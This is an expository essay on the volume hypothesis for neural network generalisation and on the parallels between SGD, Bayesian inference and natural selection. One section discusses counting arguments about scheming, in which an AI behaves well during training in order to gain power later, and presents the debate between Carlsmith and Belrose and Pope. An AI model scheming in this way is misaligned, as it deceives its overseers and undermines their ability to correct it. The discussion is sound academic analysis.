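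Differences in the amount of data may partly explain the conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, almost all either +1 or −1, to study cases that guess and check cannot reach. Their method walks through weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and favours moves towards combinations with low estimates. When the walk visits all combinations equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. Some runs took more than three weeks.

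The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of the most common networks that fit the training data, labelled "random", and of networks trained by gradient descent on batches or on the full data set. All results are for the smallest network on ten-class tasks.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, batches | MNIST, full data | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, batches | Fashion-MNIST, full data |
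|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that as data accumulate, the advantage of gradients generally shrinks and the architecture accounts for more of the result. The accuracy gap in percentage points does shrink, but it must as both methods approach 100%. The ratio of errors shrank on only one of two datasets. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-data training with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, while on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues also describe experiments by Yang and colleagues (2026) with larger training sets, in which typical fitting networks often generalised as well as highly optimised SGD or better. In one of those examples, the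 typical networks' advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

A theorem now covers random networks with continuous weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the true function, the error on new data is at most of order

w × d × W × D / n

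up to logarithmic factors. One can see roughly why by hiding the small network inside the large one. In each layer, the weights into its w units must stay close to particular values, which constrains about w × W weights. The weights into the other units can be almost anything, as long as the small network ignores those units. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, this constrains about 100,000 weights out of 10 million. The solutions that contain a good small network therefore fill a large volume, and with enough data they outweigh those that fit by accident.

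The theorem removes one objection to the volume hypothesis, that a random network that fits the training data has no reason to generalise, though it does not address SGD. It also covers data with wrong labels, but the result is less useful. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, the bound on the error is of order W × ε, so at a width W of 1,000 it is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

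### The volume around a trained network

Guess and check is infeasible for a language model, but one can estimate the volume of the region around a trained network's weights where its outputs stay nearly the same. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights, move in a random direction and record how far they can go before the outputs change noticeably. From many such distances they estimate the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in that region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is one in 10^(360 million).

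Such estimates are delicate because volume depends on distance raised to the power of the number of weights. With only 1,000 weights, increasing the distances by 10% makes the volume about 10⁴¹ times larger. Most of the volume lies in rare directions in which the network can move very far, and random directions miss them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample more often in directions they expect to be flat. This raises the estimates, but they do not know how close the results are to the true volume.

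Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit the training data but do badly on a held-out set. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This shows that a solution that generalises badly can occupy less volume, but it doesn't show how often SGD would reach either one. They think training probably doesn't sample from the posterior over weights, and find it more plausible that it reaches different low-loss regions in proportion to their volume. To test that directly, they suggest measuring the volume of the starting weights that lead to a given behaviour.

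Good performance on new data doesn't show that training has found a typical solution. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), researchers trained networks on modular arithmetic and then made them memorise noisy data. Networks sampled according to volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, fell to about 75%. Two networks can agree on a test set and still behave differently under further training. The weaker claim is only about functions, so it can't predict this difference.

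### Common phenotypes and broad peaks

Evolution also has a many-to-one map, from genotypes to phenotypes. A review by Manrubia and colleagues describes an influential tradition in biology that treats variation as raw material with no direction and holds that differences in fitness far outweigh differences in how often mutations arise. Maps such as the one from RNA sequences to folded shapes cast doubt on this, because random mutations produce some phenotypes far more often than others. The physicist Ard Louis co-wrote this review, the Boolean study and the SGD study.

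Schaper and Louis (2014) call the effect on evolution the "arrival of the frequent". Suppose a population of 2,001 produces ten mutants per generation. One mutant in 1,000 has phenotype X, which is 5% fitter than the residents, and one in a billion has phenotype Y, which is 6% fitter. In the Moran model, about 5% of X mutants and 6% of Y mutants take over, so X takes over after about 2,100 generations and Y would need about 1.8 billion. If X is also a million times more probable than Y under the neutral distribution, the free-fitness formula still gives long-run odds of about 170 to 1 for Y. But X almost certainly takes over first, and the population may not last long enough for Y to appear.

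Mingard and colleagues consider this a better analogy for SGD than the stationary distributions of physics, because their training runs also stop at the first solution. They cite work finding that the RNA shapes seen in nature are ones that random sequences often produce. Many genotypes can give the same phenotype, and many weight settings the same function, so both searches tend to find common results sooner than rare ones. However, mutations arise without regard to fitness and selection then sorts them, whereas each gradient step points towards lower loss. The size of a basin therefore depends on the gradient steps as well as on the map from weights to functions.

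Breadth can also help a phenotype after it has arrived. Suppose that a type on a narrow peak has a fitness of 2 and all its mutants die, while a type on a broad peak has a fitness of 1.8 and half its mutants keep the same phenotype. If a share U of offspring carry a mutation, the two populations grow each generation by factors of

narrow: 2 × (1 − U)

broad: 1.8 × (1 − U/2)

At U = 0.1 the factor is 1.80 for the narrow peak and 1.71 for the broad one, so selection favors the narrow peak. By U = 0.3 the factors have fallen to 1.40 and 1.53, and selection favors the broad peak. The crossover is at about U = 0.18, and biologists call the broad peak's advantage above it "survival of the flattest".

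SGD's noise has a similar effect in Smith and Le's account, where a higher temperature favours broad minima over deeper, sharper ones. The mechanism is different, though. A population on a broad fitness peak outgrows one on a sharp peak because fewer of its offspring die, whereas SGD's noise moves a single set of weights out of narrow minima more easily than out of wide ones.

### Counting arguments about trained AI systems

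Some arguments about future AI systems depend on which solutions training tends to find. One concerns scheming, in which a system behaves well during training only to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for expecting schemers. Many long-term goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training, while relatively few would make it do so for its own sake, so most systems that fit the training are schemers. He gives the argument some weight but does not treat it as conclusive. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should fail on new data, since functions that memorise vastly outnumber functions that generalise, yet trained networks generalise. The results of Mingard and colleagues support that reply, because a few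 tens of functions out of 10³⁰ received nearly all the probability. A defender of the counting argument can answer that the count should be of weight settings instead of functions, and that schemers might still occupy more volume in weight space, which none of the experiments above measures. A schemer would also do well on ordinary test data, so the finding that badly generalising networks have smaller volumes does not carry over to schemers. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming.

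## Deriving gradient steps from selection

Comparisons with a posterior concern where training runs end, but one can also derive the individual steps of gradient descent from selection. The result is gradient ascent on log fitness, which is the same as gradient descent with negative log fitness as the loss.

### One rule, two distances

Any learning algorithm, according to Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, has to maximise its improvement minus a cost for the distance it moves. For a population, let the improvement be the mean log fitness of the new frequencies x′, and let the distance be their KL divergence from the old frequencies x. The quantity to maximise is then the one that a posterior maximises, with log fitness in place of log-likelihood:

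sum of x′ᵢ × ln fᵢ − KL(x′, x)

Setting its derivative to zero for each type, with a constant λ that makes the frequencies sum to 1, gives

ln fᵢ − ln(x′ᵢ/xᵢ) − 1 − λ = 0, so x′ᵢ is proportional to xᵢ × fᵢ

In the discrete replicator equation, one generation of selection changes the frequency xᵢ of each type to xᵢfᵢ / f̄, where fᵢ is the type's fitness and f̄ is the population's mean fitness. These new frequencies maximize the mean log fitness minus the KL divergence from the old frequencies. For example, if types A, B and C have frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20% and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4, one generation raises this quantity from 0.485 to 0.642. Dividing the KL term by a number η makes the new frequencies proportional to xᵢfᵢ^η. When η is a whole number and fitnesses are constant, this is the result of η generations of selection.

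Now take a network with weights θ. Let the improvement be the fall in loss that the gradient predicts, and let the distance be the squared length of the step:

−∇L · (θ′ − θ) − |θ′ − θ|² / (2η)

The derivative is zero when θ′ = θ − η∇L, which is a step of gradient descent. A smaller learning rate η penalizes the distance between θ and θ′ more heavily.

The choice of distance affects whether an absent type can gain a share. Suppose a fourth type, D, has a fitness of 8 but no living members. Giving D any share makes the KL divergence infinite, so selection leaves it at zero. A gradient step on the frequencies, with squared distance and η = 0.1, raises D from zero to 10% of the population. Squared distance doesn't reflect that offspring come only from existing parents, which makes a type's gain proportional to its frequency.

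The first formula gives the exact improvement in mean log fitness when fitnesses are fixed, because that mean is then linear in the frequencies. The second extrapolates the fall in loss from the current slope, so it is reliable only for short steps.

### A population with a bell-shaped spread

Both derivations use the same rule, but one moves frequencies and the other moves weights. A population that varies in a continuous trait connects them. Suppose that each individual has a trait z, such as body length, and that z has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance V. Fitness f(z) can be any function. Shifting the mean changes the Gaussian's density at z by a factor of (z − m)/V per unit of shift, so mean fitness f̄ has the slope

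df̄/dm = [average of f(z) × (z − m)] / V

Selection weights each individual by f(z)/f̄. It therefore moves the mean of z by the average of f(z) × (z − m), divided by f̄. Combining the two gives

change in m = V × d(ln f̄)/dm

With several traits, V becomes their covariance matrix and the slope becomes a gradient. Biologists call the result the Lande equation. The population's mean climbs the gradient of log mean fitness, with V as the learning rate. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) points out that the averaging in f̄ smooths out fine ruggedness in the fitness function.

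The derivation assumes that the population is Gaussian before selection and that offspring resemble their parents on average. Selection can spoil the Gaussian shape, but it preserves it if log fitness is quadratic. Let ln f = −½az², with the optimum at zero and curvature a. One generation of selection then gives

1/V(new) = 1/V + a

m(new) = m / (1 + aV)

With a = 1 and a starting variance of 1, the variance falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the distance of the mean from the optimum shrinks to the same fractions of its starting value. A Bayesian who estimates an unknown quantity from measurements with an error variance of 1 gets the same sequence, with each new measurement counting for less than the one before. After 99 generations the variance is 0.01. If the optimum then moves, the mean covers only about 1% of the new distance in the next generation.

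Mutation restores the variance. If it adds 0.01 per generation, V settles where selection removes as much as mutation adds:

V² / (1 + V) = 0.01, so V ≈ 0.105

The mean then covers V/(1 + V), or about 9.5%, of the remaining distance each generation. This is gradient ascent on log fitness with a fixed learning rate of 0.095. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, gives the same number if the quantity drifts with variance 0.01 per step and each measurement has error variance 1.

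A second trait with curvature 0.01 and the same mutation variance shows how the population adjusts its own step sizes.

| Trait | Variance that the population settles at | Effective step size | Distance covered per generation | Distance covered by gradient ascent at rate 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature 1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Curvature 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 1.0% | 0.095% |

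Selection is weaker on the second trait, so more variance accumulates and the steps are about ten times larger. Plain gradient ascent would use equal steps for both traits, and steps proportional to inverse curvature would be 100 times larger for the second. The population's steps fall between these, with the same square-root scaling as AdaGrad. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) treats the Lande equation as gradient ascent with distances measured by the trait covariance, and describes a family of learning rules in which one choice of distance gives SGD and another gives the natural gradient.

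If the next generation consists of Np sampled individuals, their mean differs from the expected mean by a random error with covariance V/Np. The same matrix V therefore sets both the step sizes and the noise, as in Langevin dynamics with a preconditioner but not in SGD. If V stays constant and the steps are small, the mean has a stationary distribution proportional to f̄ raised to the power 2Np. For large populations, this exponent matches the Wright–Fisher exponent from the section on free fitness.

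The environment can also change at random from one generation to the next. The mean then follows the gradient for the current environment, as SGD follows the gradient for the current batch. Grimmer includes such changes and derives a form of stochastic gradient ascent. This noise can affect several traits at once. For example, a cold winter may favour both large bodies and thick fur.

### The closest gradient step to selection

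If log fitness is not quadratic, selection makes a Gaussian population non-Gaussian, so no change in the mean and variance reproduces the result exactly. In *Conjugate Natural Selection*, Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) prove which change comes closest.

Let ρ(h) be the frequency of type h in a family of distributions with parameters θ, such as m and V. If parameter i changes at the rate θ̇ᵢ, the log frequency of type h changes at the rate

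d ln ρ(h)/dt = sum over parameters of sᵢ(h) × θ̇ᵢ

where sᵢ(h) is the slope of ln ρ(h) with respect to parameter i. The replicator equation requires r(h) − r̄, the type's growth rate minus the mean. Raab and colleagues choose the rates θ̇ that minimise the squared gap between these two quantities, averaged over the population. This is an ordinary linear regression, with the slopes sᵢ as the explanatory variables and θ̇ as the coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives

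J θ̇ = average of s × (r − r̄) = ∇r̄

The matrix J is the Fisher information, whose entries are the averages of sᵢ × sⱼ. The second equality holds because s averages to zero and the slope of ρ is ρ × s. The solution, θ̇ = J⁻¹∇r̄, is the natural gradient. It minimizes the averaged gap because the gap's second derivative is J, which is nonnegative in every direction.

J also determines the KL divergence between neighbouring members of the family, which is approximately ½ δᵀJδ, where δ is the difference between their parameters. For small steps, trading off improvement against KL divergence while keeping the population within the family therefore gives a step along the natural gradient.

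The Gaussian population with quadratic log fitness shows the difference from a plain gradient. Its mean growth rate is −½a(m² + V). The two rules give:

| | Rate of change of m | Rate of change of V |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −am | −a/2 |
| Natural gradient | −aVm | −aV² |

If the variance V starts at 1 and a = 1, the plain gradient reduces V to zero at t = 2 and then makes it negative, which is meaningless. The natural gradient gives V = 1/(1 + t), which is the exact replicator solution because the population stays Gaussian.

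The best fit within a family of distributions can still be poor. Suppose that log fitness is −(z² − 1)², with equal peaks at −1 and 1, and that the population starts as a Gaussian centred on 0. Selection moves the population towards the two peaks. A Gaussian can't split in two, so the closest one keeps its mean at 0, where fitness has a local minimum, and its variance settles at 1/3. Raab and colleagues also warn that an optimal fit is useful only if the family suits the problem.

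An advantage of the restriction is that a Gaussian gives every value of z some probability, whereas selection leaves type D at zero. Raab and colleagues use this to search for the minimum of a function with many local minima. They track a Gaussian over candidate solutions and estimate each step from 40 samples, without simulating a population. If the growth rate is the log-likelihood of incoming data, the natural gradient is also the closest approximation to Bayesian updating within the family.

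The theorem describes a distribution over hypotheses, while ordinary training updates a single setting of the weights. We can connect the two by fixing the variance of a Gaussian over weights at V and letting only its mean move. The natural gradient for the mean is then V times the gradient of the average growth rate. If V is small and the growth rate is the negative loss, this is gradient descent with learning rate V. Selection alone would not keep V fixed, so the learning rate has to be set externally or maintained by a balance between selection and mutation.

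### The Price equation

Frank wants a form that covers both cases without assuming a Gaussian. He starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Let qᵢ be the frequency of type i, θᵢ its trait value and wᵢ its fitness divided by mean fitness, so that its new frequency is wᵢqᵢ. The change in the average is

sum of (wᵢqᵢ − qᵢ) × θᵢ + sum of wᵢqᵢ × Δθᵢ

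where Δθᵢ is the difference between the trait values of offspring and parents. The first sum holds trait values fixed and counts the change in frequencies. It is the covariance of w and θ. The second holds the new frequencies fixed and counts the change in trait values.

Suppose types A, B and C weigh 1, 2 and 3 grams and have the frequencies and fitnesses used above. The average weight is 1.7 grams with a variance of 0.61. One generation of selection raises the average by 0.458 grams. If poor food makes all offspring 0.1 grams lighter than their parents, the second sum is −0.1 and the total change is 0.358 grams.

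A covariance is a variance times a regression slope. The slope of relative fitness on weight is 0.458/0.61, or 0.75 per gram. With several traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which Frank calls the metric, and the regression slopes become the force. He calls the second sum the bias and adds a noise term with an average of zero:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The bias is the sum of a part that covaries with fitness and the plain average change in the trait. In the example, every type loses the same 0.1 grams, so the loss belongs entirely to the second part.

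Familiar learning rules are then special cases.

| Process | Metric | Force | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Covariance of the traits | Regression of fitness on the traits | Average change between parents and offspring | Drift |
| SGD | Learning rate, equal in all directions | Negative gradient of the loss | None | Batch error |
| SGD with momentum | Learning rate, reduced | Negative gradient of the loss | Carried-over part of past steps | Batch error |
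| Newton's method | Inverse curvature | Negative gradient of the loss | None | None |

Frank gets from a population to a single setting of the weights by letting the population's variance shrink towards zero, which turns the regression slope into an ordinary gradient. The covariance matrix also vanishes, so the metric has to come from something else, such as the learning rate that a programmer sets. The derivation therefore explains the source of the step size in selection but not in SGD.

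Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis", and at the end of the derivation he calls it a "notational partition of change into specific parts". The notation allows the same step to be divided in more than one way. With weight decay, Frank treats the gradient of performance as the force and places the pull towards zero in the bias, but including the penalty in the loss would move that term to the force without changing any step. Similarly, for any step that points uphill on the fitness surface, some valid metric turns the gradient into exactly that step.

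Grimmer calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative", because it sorts the parts of an algorithm without showing which evolutionary process would produce it. He also objects that Frank adds the noise term by hand instead of deriving it from drift. Grimmer instead starts with an infinitely large asexual population and follows one small part of it. Selection moves the mean of this part, and selection and mutation together change its variance. He then picks a narrower part at random from within the old one and follows that instead. This random choice produces the noise, whose variance must, to leading order, equal the mutation variance minus the change in the variance of the part being followed. He argues that SGD with this noise added is a valid simulation of Darwinian evolution.

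A single run of the algorithm is a poor guide to where the population is unless it is weighted by the fitness its lineage has accumulated, as Grimmer's method requires. In the population with curvature 1 and mutation variance 0.01, following parts whose variance is always 0.001 gives a learning rate of about 0.001 and a noise variance of 0.01. Over a long run, such a lineage typically wanders 2.2 units from the optimum, while the spread of the whole population is only 0.32. The two agree once the lineages are weighted.

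### One mutant at a time

Selection can also produce gradient steps without a spread-out population. Suppose a parent has a genome x, a list of real numbers, and a function F scores every genome. The parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, x + ε. Only one of the two lineages survives, and the mutant's chance of surviving rises with its score advantage over the copy.

If a mutation ε is tiny, its advantage is approximately ε · ∇F, the slope of F in the mutation's direction times the mutation's size. Each mutation can be paired with its mirror image, −ε, whose advantage is equally large but opposite in sign. The better of the two survives more often, so the average step points uphill. Mutations are equally likely to lean to either side of the gradient, so their sideways parts cancel and the average step is in the direction of the gradient.

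Each ingredient of the argument is an assumption about the population.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The function F stays fixed | The target moves, or depends on who else is in the population, as when a program trains against copies of itself |
| Genomes are continuous numbers in a list of fixed length | Differences between genomes replace slopes |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step tilts towards directions with larger or more frequent mutations |
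| Mutations are vanishingly small | The step reflects differences over a distance, not the slope at a point |
| Only one mutant exists at a time | Mutants also compete with one another |
| No recombination | Offspring combine mutations from several parents |

None of these assumptions holds exactly in nature. The last two can fail together without changing the result much. If genes mix freely and every mutation is tiny, each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness, and the sum of those that spread still follows the gradient on average.

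The argument determines the direction of the average step but not its length, which depends on how survival depends on the size of the advantage. A rule that accepts every improvement, however slight, takes steps of the same average length on steep and gentle slopes, whereas gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope.

The fixation probabilities from the section on free fitness give steps proportional to the gradient. In a Moran population of 101, the probabilities for a mutant with a 1% advantage and for its mirror image differ by 0.98 percentage points. With a 0.1% advantage, they differ by 0.099 points, about a tenth as much. In a population of 1,001, the difference for a 1% advantage is 0.99 points. The average step per mutant is therefore close to half the mutation variance times the gradient of log fitness, for any slope and all but the smallest populations. Population size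 mainly affects the noise, because harmful mutants fix more often in small populations.

### Experiments with mutated networks

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) works out the same idea for neural networks and tests it. Neuroevolution trains networks by mutation and selection, without gradients. In the simplest form of the method, each mutation adds an independent Gaussian number with variance σ² to every weight of one network. Selection then follows the Metropolis rule at temperature 1/β, so a mutant that raises the loss U by ΔU is kept with probability exp(−βΔU).

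For one weight, a mutation ε changes the loss by about ε times the slope. If the method kept every mutant, the average change would be zero. It rejects a share β × ε × slope of the uphill ones, so the average is minus that share times ε, taken over the uphill half of the mutations:

average change = −(βσ²/2) × slope

The average change per mutation is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The noise has variance σ² in every weight, so the process is Langevin dynamics, and in the long run it samples from the Boltzmann distribution exp(−βU). With β = 10, σ = 0.01 and a slope of 2, the average change per mutation is −0.001, while the noise is about 0.01. The downhill movement matches the random movement after roughly 100 mutations.

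If the method keeps only mutants that do not raise the loss, the average step has length σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, regardless of the gradient's size. Whitelam and colleagues equate this with clipped gradient descent, which rescales the gradient to a set length.

The main experiment trained a network with 30 hidden units and 90 weights to reproduce a sine curve by keeping only mutants that did not raise the loss. Ten mutations corresponded to one gradient step. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, though the largest weights differed somewhat. A network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights gave the same result with 100 runs. The match was closer for smaller mutations and broke down when mutations were 1,000 times larger than in the main runs.

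In a third experiment, with β = 1,000 and a network of 256 hidden units, single runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs did resemble it, but less precisely than before.

All the runs started from the same weights, and averaging their weights gives a meaningful network only while the runs stay close together. In the network with output uwx, one run could end at u = w = 1 and another at u = w = −1. Both compute the same function, but their average, u = w = 0, always outputs zero. The experiments are good evidence that tiny mutations follow the gradient early in training on simple curves, but they don't show that the method is practical for large networks.

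A rough calculation suggests that selecting among random mutations may take far more computation than gradient descent. Suppose a network has a million weights, a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 1 in every direction. A mutation that adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each weight changes the loss by about σ through the slope, but raises it by about 500,000σ² through the curvature. The slope dominates only if σ is well below 0.000002, so each mutation moves the network less than a millionth of a unit downhill on average, and each requires evaluating the loss. Computing all million slopes exactly takes only a few times as much work as one evaluation.

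### Whether the noise and the fitness match

Comparing average steps is not enough, because SGD's noise has a structure that mutation does not reproduce. Consider a network with output (u + v) × x. On every training example, the loss has the same gradient with respect to u and v, so SGD changes both by the same amount and u − v keeps its starting value. Mutations change u and v independently. A mutation that raises u and lowers v equally leaves the loss unchanged, so it often survives selection, and u − v drifts.

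The objection applies to noise from mutation. In a large population that is exposed to a different random environment in each generation, the environment acts as the batch, and its noise is correlated across traits. If u and v were two traits with the same variance, the population's mean would move equally in both. The Gaussian population in a changing environment is therefore closer to SGD than the single lineage in a fixed one, although the population must be spread out and the lineage needs only one genome.

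Whether the single-lineage model counts as SGD depends partly on the definition. If SGD is any method whose steps follow the gradient on average, the model qualifies as long as its steps are also proportional to the slope. But SGD usually refers to methods whose noise comes from random batches, and the model has no such noise. Kucharavy and colleagues proved a similar limit in 2023 for algorithms based on the Gillespie–Orr model from population genetics. Grimmer notes that their method's updates are effectively equal in all directions, which rules out preconditioned methods such as Adam.

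The score F also differs from biological fitness, which directly determines how frequencies change. In the model, the mutant's chance of survival does this, and F is only an input to that chance. Any other function that ranks genomes in the same order could replace F if the survival rule were adjusted to match, so the proof does not depend on calling F "fitness".

Grimmer similarly objects that Whitelam and colleagues take their acceptance rule from statistical physics. He is right about their algorithm, but fixation in a finite population plays the same role as the Metropolis rule, as de Vladar and Barton noted. If F is log fitness and the mutant's chance of survival is its fixation probability in a Moran population, then for tiny mutations the ratio of the average step to the noise is the same as in the Metropolis version with β = Np − 1. F is then the logarithm of an expected number of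 offspring, which biologists can measure.

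## Whether a shared equation makes training and evolution the same kind of process

Selection among fixed types follows Bayes's rule, and in some tests SGD reaches each function with a probability close to its Bayesian posterior probability. We need a further argument to conclude from these matching equations that training and evolution are the same kind of process, and Campbell supplies the first half of it.

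### The argument in seven lines

1. Bayesian inference is any process that uses Bayes's theorem to accumulate knowledge from evidence, whether or not a human carries it out.
2. Natural selection changes the frequencies of types by Bayes's theorem, with relative fitness as the evidence.
3. So natural selection is Bayesian inference.
4. SGD ends at a given network with roughly the probability that Bayesian inference assigns to it.
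5. So training is Bayesian inference too.
6. Two processes that are both Bayesian inference are the same mode of learning.
7. So natural selection and training are the same mode of learning.

Campbell argues only for lines 1 to 3. The rest extends his reasoning to training.

Line 1 looks odd to anyone who thinks only people make inferences. Campbell quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that the purpose of probability theory is to describe human inference, and replies that nothing in the algorithm requires a human. That seems right, since statisticians call a particle filter's output an inference even though the computer running it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and a Wright–Fisher population performs the same operations.

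Campbell also gives a good illustration of line 2. For an 1877 lecture, Darwin's cousin Francis Galton built a device with three compartments. Beads in the top compartment represented the parents' traits. They fell into the second, where a partition shaped like the fitness curve hid some of them. The third rescaled the remaining beads to give the next generation. Statisticians have since rediscovered the device and use it to teach Bayes's theorem.

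### Three savings accounts

Line 1 is too broad. Suppose someone puts £500 in an account that pays 2% a year, £300 in one that pays 4% and £200 in one that pays 8%. After a year the accounts hold £510, £312 and £216, or £1,038 in total. Each account's new share is its old share times its growth factor, divided by the average growth factor of 1.038. This is the replicator equation, so it is also Bayes's rule, with the growth factors as likelihoods up to a constant factor.

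| Year | Share in the 2% account | Share in the 4% account | Share in the 8% account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| 30 | 23% | 25% | 52% |
| 50 | 10% | 17% | 73% |

By year 50 the "posterior" strongly favours the third account. But this is not a discovery, because the bank's contracts set the rates from the start. Iacovacci points out that the replicator equation describes any proportional growth with normalisation, and Shalizi had already noted that Bayesian updating is a special case of it.

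Campbell could answer that line 1 also requires knowledge to accumulate. He has proposed measuring knowledge as 2^(−S), where S is the entropy in bits. An even spread over 64 hypotheses has a knowledge of 1/64, and evidence that cuts the entropy to 3 bits raises it to 1/8. But this measure doesn't separate learning from mere growth, because the savings accounts gain knowledge, from 0.36 to 0.47 over the 50 years, while the detective with the coin can lose it. Her prior of two-thirds for a fair coin has a knowledge of 0.53. If her first flip is tails, Bayes's rule lowers the probability of a fair coin to 57%, and her knowledge falls to 0.51.

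Asking where the growth rates come from separates them better. If the three investments were shares in companies that reinvest their profits, the portfolio's proportions would be evidence of how well each company had dealt with its market. Fitness is similar because it depends on how an organism's traits fare in its surroundings. That dependence, which does not appear in the equation, is why selection passes a sensible version of line 1.

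Campbell regards the breadth of his definition as a strength. He extends it to cultural change and, more speculatively, to the selection of universes and to quantum states. He also cites a claim from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that Bayesian inference can describe any random system that settles into steady long-run statistics. If the claim is true, line 3 is very easy to accept, but line 6 becomes hard to believe, because two systems with steady long-run statistics may have very little else in common.

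Campbell's disagreement with the biologist Steven Frank concerns the same issue. In a 2012 paper, Frank wrote the equations of selection in the language of information theory and said that the Bayesian analogy had never contributed much to understanding selection. Campbell replies that information theory and Bayesian probability define their terms through each other, so Frank had in effect written a Bayesian account. They don't disagree about any formula or observation. Campbell's better reply is that the Bayesian reading would let biologists borrow results from statistics and control theory, because biologists can check whether those results work.

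### What an identity can separate

Frank's later law is a rewritten form of the Price equation, which holds for any change in an average, so it covers both selection and SGD. Fitting the law is therefore no evidence that two changes have the same cause.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a biological example in which individuals with more of some heritable trait have more offspring purely by accident. The average of the trait rises, and the covariance between trait and fitness is the same as if the trait had helped. He concludes that a definition of evolution by natural selection has to say in words that variation in the trait partly caused the differences in reproduction.

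The equation splits change into two terms, one for unequal copying and one for change between parent and offspring. The sizes of these terms are more informative than the fact that the equation holds. When offspring are always the same type as their parents, all the change is in the first term. If the individuals are networks, a single training run is a population of one, so there is no unequal copying and all the change is in the second term.

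### Line 4 and the word "Bayesian"

Line 4 is only roughly true. The divergence between SGD's long-run distribution over weights and the posterior can be infinite. Mingard and colleagues compared distributions over functions, and found a much weaker match when some training labels were wrong.

"Bayesian" also has a different meaning in line 4 than in line 2, because line 4 describes where many separate runs end, not one generation of competing types. A small population with rare mutation would be a fairer comparison for SGD. But Campbell's reason for calling selection inference would not apply to it, because such a population usually contains only one type and so has no frequencies to update.

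### Three levels of comparison

Line 6 depends on what "the same mode of learning" means. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves and what an ideal solution would look like, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. He compared this with bird flight, where aerodynamics explains the shape of wings and feathers alone do not. An aeroplane and a sparrow both have to produce lift, but they use different procedures and parts.

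The results on selection and training match at different levels:

| Comparison | Problem solved | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among fixed types and Bayes's rule | Same | Same: reweight every candidate at once |
| Wright–Fisher population and particle filter | Same | Same, step for step |
| SGD and the posterior over functions | Roughly the same on clean data | Different: SGD weighs no candidates against each other |
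| Selection of tiny mutations and gradient descent | Same: climb one fixed score | Same average step, different noise and cost |

None of them matches at the physical level. Czégel and colleagues also sort the analogies between Bayesian learning and evolution by level and discuss their limits at the levels of problem and procedure.

A mode of learning is defined by its procedure, but the match between SGD and the posterior is at the level of the problem. Lines 4 and 5 could therefore be exactly true and still leave line 7 open. The result about tiny mutations bears most directly on line 7, but it covers only the average step, under assumptions that no natural population fully meets.

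### What makes a process Darwinian

The best-known tests that biologists and philosophers use for whether a process is evolution by natural selection come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In his 1980 version, which Godfrey-Smith quotes with a small change, individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. These conditions describe a whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls this use of "natural selection" "capacious". The replicator equation without mutation covers only the sorting part of the cycle, so line 3 is a claim about sorting.

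*Novelty and imitation within the brain*, which explores whether patterns of neural activity could evolve, says that a Darwinian process needs replicating units, hereditary variation and selection. These conditions don't specify what the units are made of, so one can ask whether neural networks in training meet them.

A single SGD run has no differences in reproduction. Even if we call the network before a step the parent and the network after it the offspring, every parent leaves exactly one offspring. Ten runs from different starting weights vary, but none reproduces. If an engineer trains ten networks and keeps the best, the result resembles a case that Godfrey-Smith calls culling, in which some individuals die of disease and nobody has offspring. He counts culling as part of evolution by natural selection but not as an instance of it, though he warns against drawing the border too sharply.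 *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) argues that selection does not require heredity at all. On that view, keeping the best network is selection, though training the ten networks still isn't.

By Godfrey-Smith's criteria, SGD is not evolution because it has no reproducing rivals. People often point instead to the fact that mutations are blind while gradient steps point downhill, but he deliberately does not require mutations to be random. If mutations tended to be helpful, selection could still act on them, although it would explain less of the result.

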